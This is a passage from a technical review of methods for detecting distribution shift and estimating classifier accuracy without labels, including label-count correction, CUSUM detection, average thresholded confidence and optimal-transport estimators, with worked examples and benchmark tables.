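The running example has only two classes, one of which shifts, so pooling the inputs only halves the shift. With many classes, pooling dilutes it much more. Suppose one of 43 equally common classes shifts by a distance of 0.5. The distance between the pooled data sets is then at most 0.5/43, or about 0.012, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs roughly 27,000 items per data set to reach its critical value. If the classifier still puts the shifted items in the right group, testing each group separately needs about 1,300 items per data set, including an allowance for running 43 tests.

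This is the best argument for grouping by predicted label, and an experiment in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* by Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) supports it. They trained a model to sort ImageNet photographs into six broad classes made up of several narrower ones each. To make a class drift, they changed which narrower classes it contained. They compared two tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance calculated from how similar pairs of items are. The standard test compared all the images at once, while theirs compared images that had received similar predictions from the model.

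The test that took predictions into account was more powerful than the one that did not when one or two of the six classes had drifted, and equally powerful when three or more had. It gives more weight to pairs of images with similar predictions instead of sorting images into strict groups, and it uses the model's output for all six classes, not only the class it chooses.

Cobb and Van Looveren designed their test to ignore changes in how often the model makes each prediction. To check this, they built batches containing only images that the model assigned to some of the six classes, and the test did not raise excess alarms. But they selected these images by predicted class. If the true class proportions change instead, the mix of true classes inside each predicted class can change, which is how the 90% case produced a distance of 0.218.

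Grouping can also help an investigator find the source of a shift. DriftLens shows how far each predicted class has moved and picks out typical examples of the change. Greco and colleagues found that DriftLens beat earlier detectors in 15 of 17 cases across text, images and audio, and that its distances had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the severity of the drift. These results do not show how much the grouping contributed, because DriftLens also compares each window as a whole. Greco and colleagues added that comparison to a preliminary version that only looked at each label separately.

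A class-by-class comparison with predicted labels locates a shift in a region of inputs, which may or may not correspond to a true class. When class 1 moves to N(0,1), predicted class 1 has the larger distance (0.247 against about 0.04), so the monitor identifies the right class. When class 1 grows to 90%, predicted class 0 has the larger distance (0.218 against 0.064), although the growth was in class 1 and neither class changed internally.

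Grouping also requires more data per window. To estimate a covariance matrix properly for each predicted class, DriftLens needs at least as many items in that class as the embedding has dimensions, so it compresses the embeddings first. For balanced data, Greco and colleagues suggest keeping about as many dimensions as there are items per class in a window. With 430 items and 43 classes, that would be about ten dimensions.

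### Comparisons with true labels

Researchers in domain adaptation take a classifier trained on labelled data from one source, such as product photographs, and adapt it to unlabelled data from another, such as webcam images. Some methods try to make each class look alike in both data sets. This requires labels for the unlabelled data, so these methods also use predicted labels in place of true ones. The benchmark data sets include true labels for those items, so researchers can check how much the predicted labels distort the result.

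In *Contrastive Adaptation Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to reduce the distance between matching classes and increase the distance between different ones. They estimated the missing labels by clustering the network's features. On one task, adapting from online product photographs to digital camera pictures, they also computed their distance measure with true labels during training. The true-label measure fell steadily, and they concluded that the version with estimated labels was a good proxy for it. The finished network was 95.0% accurate on that task, so the estimated labels were probably mostly right by the end of training.

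Kang and colleagues argue that their measure tolerates wrong labels because it depends on averages, and with plenty of data a few errors are unlikely to change an average much. That is reasonable if the errors are scattered at random, but classifiers tend to make mistakes in particular places. *CA-UDA* (2022) notes that items near the edge of a cluster or far from the centre of their class are at risk of being mislabelled. In the running example, all the errors in a group come from one side of the threshold, and the false distance of 0.159 remains however many items the monitor collects.

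Kang and colleagues also used the network's own decisions as labels instead of the clusters. Average accuracy after adaptation fell from 90.6% to 88.1% on Office-31, a collection of pictures of office objects, and from 87.2% to 77.5% on VisDA-2017, which tests adaptation from synthetic to real images. Both results were still better than those of JAN, an earlier method that ignores classes and reached 84.3% and 65.7%. Predicted labels were therefore useful, although part of the advantage over JAN may come from how Kang and colleagues sampled the data.

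In *Implicit Class-Conditioned Domain Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Jiang, Lao and colleagues (2020) explicitly used the distribution of inputs given the predicted label to approximate the distribution given the true label. They tested balanced training batches on Office-Home, which has 65 classes of everyday objects. Batches chosen by predicted label gave better results than random batches of the unlabelled data, but batches chosen by true label were consistently the best.

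These experiments measure a network's accuracy after adaptation. A closer parallel to monitoring is the Dispersion Score in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023), which measures how far apart the classes are in a network's features and uses this to predict accuracy on corrupted images. Across three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average R² (the share of the variation in accuracy that the score accounts for) was nearly the same with predicted labels (0.972) as with true labels (0.970). On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the score predicted one network's accuracy better with predicted labels, with an R² of 0.952 against 0.915.

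These results support using predicted labels, but the two versions still give different scores. In the running example, the distance between the true class means falls from 2 to 1 when class 1 moves, a drop of 50%. The distance between the predicted class means falls from 2.33 to 1.84, a drop of only 21%. The score based on predicted labels is too high and changes too little, but it moves in the right direction. If it does so consistently, a curve fitted to labelled examples can still convert it into a good estimate of accuracy.

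The study suggests that predicted labels work well because a trained network still partly recognises most corrupted images and so keeps images of the same class together. It also reports a failure with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes made to an input to cause a mistake. These changes can move inputs deep into the wrong cluster, and the predicted classes may then look well separated even though many labels are wrong.

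## The view that counts of predictions suffice once corrected

A classifier can mislabel many items and still give reliable information about how common each class is, provided its errors follow a known and stable pattern. Lipton and colleagues built a monitoring method on this idea. Developers can use it without knowing which items the classifier got wrong, as long as they use the reference data to measure how often it makes each kind of mistake.

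The motivating example is a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. In August, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the model labels about 0.1% positive. In January it labels 5% positive, but the true figure may be quite different. To use invented numbers, suppose the model detects half of all pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of other patients. It would then label about 0.1% of patients positive in August, but 5% positives in January would mean that about 9.9% of patients have pneumonia.

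### The equation and its assumptions

Let π_j be the share of operational items that truly belong to class j, and q_i the share that the classifier assigns to class i. Let C_ij be the probability that an item of class j receives the predicted label i. Adding up the contributions of all the classes gives:

q_i = Σ_j C_ij π_j, or in matrix form q = Cπ

The monitor counts the predicted labels to get their proportions q, derives the matrix C from the confusion matrix of the reference data, and solves for the true class proportions, π = C⁻¹q.

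The monitor can reuse C from the reference data only under label shift. In that case, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so the classifier's error rates within each class do too. Every class in the operational data must also occur in the reference data, since otherwise C has no column for it. C must also be invertible, which with two classes means that the classifier assigns class 1 at different rates to items of the two classes.

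The correction does not require high accuracy. A classifier that swapped the two labels on every item would have an invertible confusion matrix, and its counts would be as informative as a perfect classifier's. Developers can check whether the matrix is invertible before deployment, whereas label shift is an assumption about data they have not yet seen.

Under these assumptions, Lipton and colleagues prove that the class proportions have changed if and only if the proportions of predicted labels have changed. If π stays the same, so do the predicted proportions Cπ. Conversely, if two sets of class proportions π and π′ gave the same predicted proportions, then C(π − π′) would be zero. C is invertible, so it maps only the zero vector to zero, and π and π′ must be equal. A test for a change in the proportions of predicted labels therefore also tests for a change in the true class proportions,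 even though no operational item has a true label.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of accuracy, which is the share of each class that the classifier recognises, averaged across classes with weights π. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that accuracy then cannot fall below the lowest of these shares.

### The bias of uncorrected counts

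For two classes, let π be the true share of class 1 and q the share assigned to it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of class 1 that the classifier recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of class 0 that it wrongly assigns to class 1. The equation becomes:

q = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)

In the running example, these rates are 84.1% and 15.9%. If class 1 falls from 50% of items to 10%, the classifier assigns class 1 to 22.7% of them. The true change of 40 percentage points appears as a change of only 27.3, because every change shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR, which is 0.683. Collecting more operational data does not remove this bias, but rearranging the equation does:

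π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Entering 22.7% gives 10%, the correct answer.

Epidemiologists faced this problem long before machine learning, because counting the positive results of a medical test with known error rates also gives the wrong number of sick people. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, trace the correction to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. It later became a standard method in quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates class proportions instead of labelling individual items. Quantification researchers call the uncorrected method "classify and count" and the corrected one "adjusted count". Lipton and colleagues learned of this earlier work only after submitting their paper. They added error guarantees and applied the method to high-dimensional inputs such as images.

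### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.683 removes the bias but also magnifies chance errors. If the error rates are known exactly, the variance of the corrected estimate from m operational items is q(1 − q) / [m (TPR − FPR)²]. Matching the precision of true labels therefore takes about 2.1 times as many items when the classes are equally common, and 4.2 times as many at a prevalence of 10%. Detecting the fall from 50% to 10% takes about 24 items in each data set, compared with 10 if every item had a true label.

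The reference data also limit precision, because the error rates are estimated from them. Vaz and colleagues prove that more unlabelled data cannot make up for a small labelled sample, whatever the method. In the running example, at a prevalence of 10%, their formula shows that 1,000 reference items, half from each class, leave a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points however many operational items there are.

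The monitor can reduce the number of extra items it needs. Inputs of 0.1 and 3 get the same predicted label, although the second is much stronger evidence of class 1. Vaz and colleagues show that the correction also works with other functions of the input, including the classifier's estimated probability of class 1. The monitor averages these probabilities over the operational data and compares the result with the averages for the two reference classes. If the probabilities are well calibrated on the reference data, the monitor needs 1.8 times as many items at equal class proportions, instead of 2.1 times.

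### Detecting shifts in images

Lipton and colleagues tested shift detection on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network on 20,000 images, removed a share of the fives to change the class proportions, and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the network's outputs. With no shift, the test raised false alarms at the intended rate. With half the fives removed, it was more powerful than a kernel test that compared the images directly, and nearly as powerful as an ideal test that used the true labels. Training the network for longer made the test more powerful.

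They also estimated how much each class had grown or shrunk. Their estimates' error fell faster with sample size than that of kernel mean matching, an earlier method that compares the inputs themselves and could handle only about 8,000 images. However, their method did worse on very small data sets, because it used half the labelled data to train the network and the other half to measure the network's errors.

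Counts can also reveal other kinds of shift, as they did when class 1 moved in the running example. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated images, made adversarial changes and removed some or all of the images in one class. They compared tests on the network's predicted labels with tests on its scores for all ten classes. The table gives the average share of shifts that each test detected.

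| What the test compares | 100 operational images | 10,000 operational images |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | 22% | 57% |
| Full output scores | 47% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 72% |

The full scores did better than the raw pixels, but the counts of predicted labels did worse. The scores detected strong noise in 63% of cases with 100 images and in every case with 10,000. They detected the removal of images from one class, which is a pure label shift, in only 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. The method was designed for label shift, but some of these shifts were tiny. For example, removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%.

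An alarm may also come from a harmless shift. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's own training and test images, which were supposed to come from the same distribution. It was partly due to the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. When they checked whether the shift was harmful, they found no cause for concern.

### Watching a stream

These tests compare two complete batches, but a monitor often receives one item at a time and should raise an alarm as early as possible. Evans and G'Sell use a method called CUSUM, which maintains a running measure R of the evidence for a change. Each new input x updates it:

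R_new = max(1, R_old) × λ(x)

Here λ(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the input is after the change divided by how common it was before. Under label shift, this ratio is a linear function of p, the pre-change probability that an item with this input belongs to class 1, so it can be computed from the classifier's score. If class 1 falls from 50% to 10% of items in the running example, λ is 1.8 − 1.6p. An input of −1 then multiplies R by 1.61, and an input of +1 multiplies it by 0.39. The monitor raises an alarm when R crosses a threshold, which the operator sets based on how many false alarms they can tolerate.

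In simulations where class 1 grew from 40% to 70%, this method needed 28.8 observations on average to raise an alarm. The best possible detector needed 29.0, a difference within simulation error. Both had thresholds that gave about one false alarm every 500 observations. The method also worked on data from 5,720 feverish children in Vietnamese hospitals, 30% of whom had dengue. Evans and G'Sell resampled the patients to simulate an outbreak that raised the share with dengue to 68%. The detector needed about 26 patients when it used the classifier's probabilities and about 12 when it used the patients' true disease status. Converting the probabilities to yes-or-no decisions made detection slower.

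They also tested what happens when the classes themselves move. In the worst case, class 0 moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and class 1 from (1.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 0.5), while class 1 again grew from 40% to 70%. The average detection delay was 541 observations, compared with 28.9 for the best possible detector. A monitor that gives a false alarm every 500 observations when nothing has changed would have done about as well by chance. The movements nearly cancel out, since the average value of each feature rises only from 0.60 to 0.65. A method that applied repeated tests to the classifier's scores without assuming label shift took 177 observations.

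### When uncorrected counts do better

Even under a genuine label shift, the correction can make the estimate worse. If class 1 falls from 50% to 48% in the running example, the uncorrected count is biased by only 0.6 percentage points. With 500 operational items, the correction removes that bias but raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.3.

Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments. They compared uncorrected counts with a version of the confusion-matrix correction that guards against unstable estimates. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in the estimated ratio of each class's new proportion to its old one. In a typical large shift, one of the ten classes made up 44% of the items and several almost disappeared. In a typical small shift, every class stayed between about 6% and 13%.

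| Data and shift | Reference items | Uncorrected counts | Corrected counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large | 1,000 | 53.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 4,000 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, small | 500 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| MNIST, small | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The correction is clearly worthwhile for large shifts, but for small ones its value depends on the number of reference items. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting the classifier only after a test has found that a shift is likely.

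Zhang and colleagues propose an estimator that first counts the labels of the most confident predictions, then works through the less confident ones, adjusting each to the class proportions found so far. For the large shift on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 reference items, its error was 2.3 when the network's scores were well calibrated, but 17.7 with the raw scores. The confusion-matrix correction had an error of 6.1 with raw scores, because the matrix compensates for systematic errors.

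Two other recent papers change the estimator but still assume label shift, so their methods aren't designed for cases where the inputs within a class have changed. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates class proportions online, and *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) combines labelled data, unlabelled data and a prediction model.

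### 25% or 50%?

When class 1 moves to N(0,1), it remains half of all items, but the classifier assigns only 32.9% of items to it. The correction uses the old error rates, so it estimates the class's share as (0.329 − 0.159) / 0.683, or 25%, which wrongly suggests that the class has halved.

The correction increased the underestimate from 17.1 percentage points (the pseudo-label shift described in the introduction) to 25. The accuracy estimate is also too high. The classifier used to recognise 84.1% of each class, so the estimate, a weighted average of those two rates, is 84.1% whatever the weights, but the true accuracy is now 67.1%.

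Acting on the estimate can reduce accuracy further. When class proportions change under label shift, the standard response is to apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new to its old proportion, then rescaling. With class 1 estimated at 25%, this moves the threshold from 0 to 0.55. Because class 1 has actually moved rather than shrunk, accuracy falls from 67.1% to 61.5%. The best threshold is −0.5, so the adjustment goes in the wrong direction. If class 1 had shrunk to 25%, the same adjustment would have raised accuracy from 84.1% to 87.3%.

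*Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) proposes adjustments guaranteed to reduce a chosen loss on the classifier's probabilities under any type of shift. However, the guarantee requires the exact class proportions, and in this example the count gives the wrong proportions.

The alarm itself was still justified, since the data had changed. The mistake lies in interpreting the change as a label shift.

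### Checking for label shift

*Robust Label Shift Quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) explains that under label shift, the operational inputs must be a mixture of the old class distributions in new proportions. A monitor can check this without labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest building the mixture by weighting the reference items according to the estimated proportions. A kernel test then compares it with the operational inputs. If the difference is larger than chance and estimation error can explain, label shift is not a good description of the change.

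In the running example, the estimated mixture contains 75% old class 0 and 25% old class 1. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the actual inputs is only 0.052. The test would need about 1,400 items in each data set to reach its critical value, more than twenty times the roughly 64 needed to detect a change from the count. An operator could therefore know about the shift long before having any evidence against the wrong explanation.

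This check needs the inputs or at least the classifier's scores, because counts of predicted labels are not enough. Two classes give one observed count and one unknown proportion, so any count between 15.9% and 84.1% of items fits some proportion. Only a count outside that range is suspicious. For instance, if class 1 moved to N(−2,1), the classifier would assign 9.1% of items to class 1 and the corrected estimate would be −10%. Lipton and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, and Vaz and colleagues trim theirs to between 0 and 1. This is sensible when estimating a proportion, since chance can push the estimate for a rare class below zero, but a monitor should keep the original value because it may be a warning.

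Vaz and colleagues also show that the correction works under a weaker assumption than full label shift. The inputs within a class may change as long as the distribution of the classifier's output for that class does not. They propose a test for this assumption, but some violations cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose class 1 is a disease, and a new variant gives half the patients exactly the same inputs as healthy people. The disease still affects 50% of people, but the operational inputs are now 75% old class 0 and 25% old class 1. A real fall in prevalence to 25% would produce the same mixture, so every check on the inputs would pass even with unlimited data, although the classifier's accuracy is 67.1%.

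*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that assumptions such as label shift cannot be verified without labels from the new data. The review mentions comparing the old class proportions with the predicted new ones as a test for label shift. If the shift is a label shift, this comparison shows whether the proportions have changed, but it cannot establish what type of shift it is.

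A few true labels can be enough to settle the question. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses labels that arrive one at a time to check a correction already proposed, for example from domain knowledge. It still recommends methods like that of Lipton and colleagues for estimating the size of a label shift from plentiful unlabelled data. In the disease-variant example, 40 people chosen at random and tested properly would show a prevalence of 50%, give or take about 8 percentage points, which is enough to reject 25%.

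## The view that confidence scores show which labels to trust

The basic correction of counts treats all predicted labels alike, however confident the classifier was. A monitor that uses confidence scores can weight some labels more than others, and it does not require the assumption that the inputs within each class have stayed the same.

The argument for using confidence is short. If a classifier is calibrated on the operational data, then the share of right decisions at each level of confidence c is c itself. Averaging over all levels of confidence gives:

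accuracy = Σ_c (share of items with confidence c) × c = average confidence

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so nobody has to label data to estimate accuracy. The two can also be equal without perfect calibration, because overconfidence on some items can cancel underconfidence on others.

Confidence scores are most reliable under covariate shift. Because P(Y|X) stays the same, scores that match the true class probabilities at every input remain correct when the distribution of inputs changes. If the inputs in the running example become evenly spread between −0.5 and 0.5, accuracy and average confidence both fall to 62.0%. This agreement depends on the scores being right at each input. A classifier that is calibrated over the reference data as a whole can still be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, and a covariate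 shift towards the inputs where it is overconfident would make its average confidence too high.

### Average confidence in practice

Neural networks usually compute a raw score for each class and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Many networks are overconfident even on data like their training data, so developers often apply temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled reference data. This changes the confidence but not the predicted label.

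Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, measured how much temperature scaling helps. They estimated a network's accuracy on many shifted data sets and checked the estimates against the true labels. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, temperature scaling reduced the average error of estimates based on average confidence from 18.1 percentage points to 6.0. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the error only from 16.5 points to 11.9. For radar, Zang and colleagues note that detectors tend to become overconfident on unfamiliar echoes and may assign high confidence to the wrong class.

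A variant called difference of confidences starts with the measured accuracy on the reference data and subtracts the fall in average confidence since then. This corrects for any overconfidence that existed before deployment and has stayed constant. In the running example, the classifier was calibrated before deployment, so both methods give the same estimate. After class 1 moves to N(0,1), that estimate is 81.0%, while the true accuracy is 67.1%.

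### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts the items below a confidence threshold instead of averaging the scores. The classifier's developers first measure its error rate on labelled reference data that it was not trained on. They then choose the threshold so that the share of reference items below it equals that error rate. After deployment, the share of operational items below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

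In the running example, the threshold is 65.8% because 15.9% of reference items have confidence below it, which matches the error rate before deployment. After class 1 moves to N(0,1), 20.8% of items fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 79.2%. This is slightly better than the estimate from average confidence, but still 12 points too high.

The threshold does not separate right labels from wrong ones, since even before deployment the classifier is right about most of the items below it and wrong about some of those above it. The number of items above the threshold merely equals the number classified correctly, and the estimate is good only if the two numbers still match after the shift. They may differ even in the covariate shift where average confidence is exact. When the inputs gather between −0.5 and 0.5, ATC estimates the accuracy at 34.4% instead of 62.0%, because almost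 two-thirds of the items are now below the threshold.

Garg and colleagues give an artificial case in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly. Each item has one reliable feature and one misleading feature, which usually agrees with the label but doesn't cause it. A linear classifier relies partly on the misleading feature, and the shift changes how often that feature agrees with the label. All the classifier's errors and all the items below the confidence threshold come from the group in which the misleading feature disagrees with the label. If that group doubles in size, both totals double, so they stay equal. They can differ if the distribution of the reliable feature changes too. For instance, ATC can overestimate accuracy when that feature's range shrinks.

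Garg and colleagues tried two scores, the largest probability and entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread over all the classes. With two classes, both scores rank the items in the same order, so they give the same estimate. The table shows the entropy version's average errors, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
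| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Nonliving-26 groups ImageNet photographs into 26 broad classes of objects. The test images in the last row belong to these classes but show kinds of object that were missing from the training data. A network can label such an image wrongly with high confidence. ATC reduces the error here too, but an estimate that is off by 18 points on average would not be much use to an operator.

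Some earlier methods use labelled examples of shifted data to fit a line that converts a fall in confidence into a fall in accuracy. Garg and colleagues fitted such a line to corrupted and naturally shifted images of familiar subgroups in Living-17, a similar collection of animals. On new subgroups, the line reduced the error of difference of confidences from 24.4 points to 13.3, while ATC's error was 10.2 without any labelled shifted examples. The line helped, but the relation between confidence and accuracy was different for the new animals. Farhad and colleagues had the same difficulty when they calibrated SafeML's score on fog and applied it to blur.

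### Watching the uncertain region

An operator can also use confidence to decide when to look for a problem, without estimating accuracy. In *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) monitor the margin density, which is the share of items that fall in the classifier's region of uncertainty. A support vector machine has such a region by design, because it is trained to find a boundary with a wide, nearly empty band on either side. For classifiers without one, such as decision trees, Sethi and Kantardzic train several copies on random subsets of the features and derive the region from this ensemble.

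Sethi and Kantardzic leave out the rest of the input distribution because the same change in the data can ruin one classifier and leave another unaffected, depending on which features each one uses. A test on the inputs alone raises the same alarm for both. In security applications, an attacker could even cause false alarms to make the defenders waste money on labelling. On six data sets with artificial drift and four from computer security, Sethi and Kantardzic found that margin density raised far fewer false alarms than detectors based on the inputs and performed comparably to a detector with all the true labels.

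The running example partly supports the argument. If the uncertain region runs from −0.5 to 0.5, it contains 24.2% of items both before deployment and after class 1 grows to 90%, so this harmless shift causes no alarm. When class 1 moves to N(0,1), the share in the region rises to 31.2%. A test for this difference would need about 310 items in each data set, compared with about 64 for a test on the counts of predicted labels.

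But if class 1 moves further, to N(−1,1), it has the same distribution as class 0, and no classifier can tell them apart. Accuracy is 50.0%, yet margin density and average confidence have returned to their old values of 24.2% and 84.1%. Most of class 1 is now past the uncertain region, where the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label.

### The distance to the classifier's own labels

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that average confidence implicitly uses predicted labels as if they were true, and that no other choice of labels would give a lower estimate of the error.

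Their proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Here, one distribution is made up of the classifier's outputs, each a list of class probabilities for one item. The other is made up of labels, each written as a list with a 1 for its own class and a 0 for the rest. The cost of moving an output to a label is the largest difference between the two lists in any position, which always equals one minus the probability the classifier gave to that class. If an output is 70% class 1 and 30% class 0, moving it to label 1 costs 0.3 and moving it to label 0 costs 0.7.

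The label closest to any output is the one with the highest probability, which is the predicted label, and its distance from the output is one minus the confidence. If every item gets its predicted label, the average distance is one minus the average confidence, which is the error rate estimated from average confidence. No other set of labels can have a smaller average distance, because every item already has its closest label.

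Suppose a classifier gives four items probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 for class 1. It labels them 1, 1, 1 and 0. By the classifier's own scores, these labels have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 of being wrong, so the estimated error rate is 25%. If only two of the four items belong to class 1, one of the three items labeled 1 must be relabeled 0. Relabeling the third item increases the estimate least, raising that item's probability of error from 0.4 to 0.6 and the estimated error rate to 30%.

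Average confidence is circular because it estimates the error rate as the distance between the classifier's outputs and labels derived from those same outputs. This distance still equals the true error rate if the scores are calibrated on the operational data. Otherwise, the calculation contains no information from outside the classifier that could correct the estimate.

### A lower limit on the true error

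The pseudo-label shift is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true class proportions, for any number of classes. It is 17.1 points when class 1 moves to N(0,1).

The true error rate is never lower than the pseudo-label shift. If the classifier assigns class 0 to 67.1% of items and only 50% belong there, at least 17.1% of all items are misclassified. With more classes, each class that is assigned too many items contains at least as many errors as its surplus. The true error rate can be much higher than the shift because errors in opposite directions cancel in the counts. In this example the error rate is 32.9%, and before deployment it was 15.9% with no pseudo-label shift.

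Average confidence is certain to be too optimistic when its estimated error rate is below the pseudo-label shift, because the true error rate is at least as large as that shift. For example, when class 1 lies on top of class 0, the classifier assigns only 15.9% of items to class 1 instead of 50%, a pseudo-label shift of 34.1 points. The error rate estimated from average confidence is 15.9%, while the true rate is 50%.

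On corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lu and colleagues found that average confidence had larger errors where the pseudo-label shift was larger. They have no theory of why miscalibration and pseudo-label shift go together. A monitor also cannot calculate the pseudo-label shift from unlabelled data, because the calculation requires the true label proportions.

### Using the reference proportions instead

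Lu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the class proportions are the same as before deployment. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), assigns a label to every operational item so that the class proportions match those in the reference data. It chooses the assignment with the lowest average transport cost and uses that cost as the estimated error rate.

The COT estimate of the error rate is never lower than the one from average confidence, because the classifier gives no label a higher probability than the one it predicts. If the assumption about proportions holds, the COT estimate is also at least half the pseudo-label shift. The share of items that must receive a label other than their predicted one is at least as large as the pseudo-label shift, and each of those items counts as at least ½ of an error because the classifier gave its new label a probability of at most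 ½. The estimate from average confidence can be close to zero however large the pseudo-label shift is.

In the running example, COT must label half the items class 1, so it gives that label to everything above −0.5, the midpoint of the operational inputs. The classifier had assigned the items between −0.5 and 0 to class 0. Most of them belong to class 1 after the shift, so COT's labels are better than the classifier's. But the accuracy estimate improves only a little, from 81.0% to 76.8%, when the true accuracy is 67.1%. COT still calculates its transport costs from the old probabilities, which no longer match the data.

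Another version, COTT, adds a threshold to COT. It matches the reference items to labels in the same way, then sets the threshold so that the share of items with costs at or above it equals the known error rate. The estimated error rate is the share of operational items with costs at or above that threshold. Lu and colleagues added the threshold because an average is sensitive to a few extreme costs. They also found that, even on data where a network performs very badly, many items have costs near zero, which lowers the average. In the running example, COTT estimates the accuracy at 73.2%, the closest estimate from the four methods.

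The table compares them under different changes.

| Change after deployment | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Class 1 moves to N(0,1) | 67.1% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Class 1 moves onto class 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| Inputs gather between −0.5 and 0.5 | 62.0% | 62.0% | 34.4% | 62.0% | 34.4% |
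| Class 1 grows to 90% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% | 65.8% |
| Classes swap meaning | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

When class 1 grows to 90%, average confidence and ATC estimate the error correctly only because the two classes are symmetric. The transport methods are wrong because COT assigns half the items to class 0 when only a tenth belong there, and counts the mismatch as error.

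COT and the correction of counts lead to opposite conclusions from the same evidence, a fall from 50% to 32.9% in the share of items assigned to class 1. Under the correction, class 1 has shrunk to 25% of the items and accuracy is still 84.1%. COT assumes that class 1 still makes up half of the items, so the fall implies that the classifier is making more mistakes. COT is closer to the truth if class 1 has moved, but if class 1 has shrunk to 25%, the correction is exactly right and COT's accuracy estimate of 79.0% is too low. An operator needs other evidence to judge which quantity is more likely to have stayed the same.

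### The 2023 benchmark

Lu and colleagues tested these methods on eleven image and text datasets. The synthetic shifts were 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. Other shifts involved new subgroups within familiar classes, or data from a different source, such as tissue images from hospitals that use different stains. The researchers trained three networks on each dataset, applied temperature scaling, and used true labels only to check the estimates. The table shows the average error in percentage points, with entropy as the score for ATC.

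| Data and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 10.8 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon, product reviews | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
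| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT was more accurate than average confidence on every collection, and COTT was the best method on most of the image data. On Nonliving-26, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% for some shifts where the true rate was close to 100%. COT and COTT avoided failures of that size, although COTT's estimates were still off by 10.5 points on average.

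The image collections suit COT because most of them have the same class proportions before and after the shift. The proportions change in CivilComments, where COTT had the largest error of the four. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the change in proportions, which makes COTT overestimate the error rate. How much worse COTT does is uncertain, since results on CivilComments vary a lot between studies. Using the same type of language model, Garg and colleagues found an error of 11.0 points for average confidence, while Lu and colleagues found 1.5. For the Amazon reviews, the two studies' results are close, at 2.4 and 2.6 points.

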